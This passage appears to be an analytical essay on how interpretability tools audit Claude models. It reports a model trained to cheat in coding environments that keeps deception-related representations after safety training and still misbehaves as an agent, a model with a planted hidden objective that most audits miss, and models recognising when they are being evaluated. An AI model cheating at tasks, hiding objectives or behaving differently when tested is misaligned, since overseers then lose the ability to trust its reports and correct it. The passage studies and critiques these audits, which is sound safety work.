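After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the model's J-space while it worked uninterrupted. When the researchers ablated these representations, most of the improvement disappeared. This is good evidence that the training worked at least partly through them. But the researchers had strengthened a principle rather than found and removed an unwanted objective. The ablation result also suggests that whatever made the model behave worse before the training was still at least partly present.

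The lens has also shown what remains in a model after safety training. Anthropic's researchers applied it to the model that had learned to cheat in programming environments, at four stages of its training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made it begin its answer with "I", and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens's output. These words were almost absent from a version without the special training, common once the model had read documents about cheating but not yet practised it, and more common after reinforcement learning.

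Safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent. The lens showed fewer deception words than before, but some remained. A developer who had run only the chat tests might have thought the problem was solved, and the remaining words would have been a reason to keep looking. The comparison is informative because the researchers had a version of the model without the special training. Developers rarely have such a version when nobody planted the tendency.

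### When the developer is also the auditor

Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and cases in which a tool found something make better illustrations than cases in which it did not. Audits of Marks and colleagues' model, which has a planted objective, give some idea of how much the tools miss. According to Anthropic, AI agents with an autoencoder but no training data identified the objective in 12% to 15% of audits, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder is an improvement, but an audit of this kind that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a released model has no hidden objective.

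The auditors are also not very independent of the models they audit. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evaluators are largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to natural language autoencoders, since they start as copies of the model under investigation and Claude models often grade the resulting text.

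The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and some outside evidence supports this. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in its Opus 4.6 system card. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards, it identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Counting only the spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

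Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has since rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The company attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it read in a model's activations. It kept that rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

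Comparing one released model with the next does not show what interpretation contributed either, because developers change many things between models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of its measures of alignment, but any of those changes could be responsible. Anthropic could have run a cleaner test on the language problem in Opus 4.6 by training two copies of the same early version of the model, one with the faulty examples and one without, and keeping everything else the same. Outside testers who did not know which copy was which could then have counted the replies in the wrong language.
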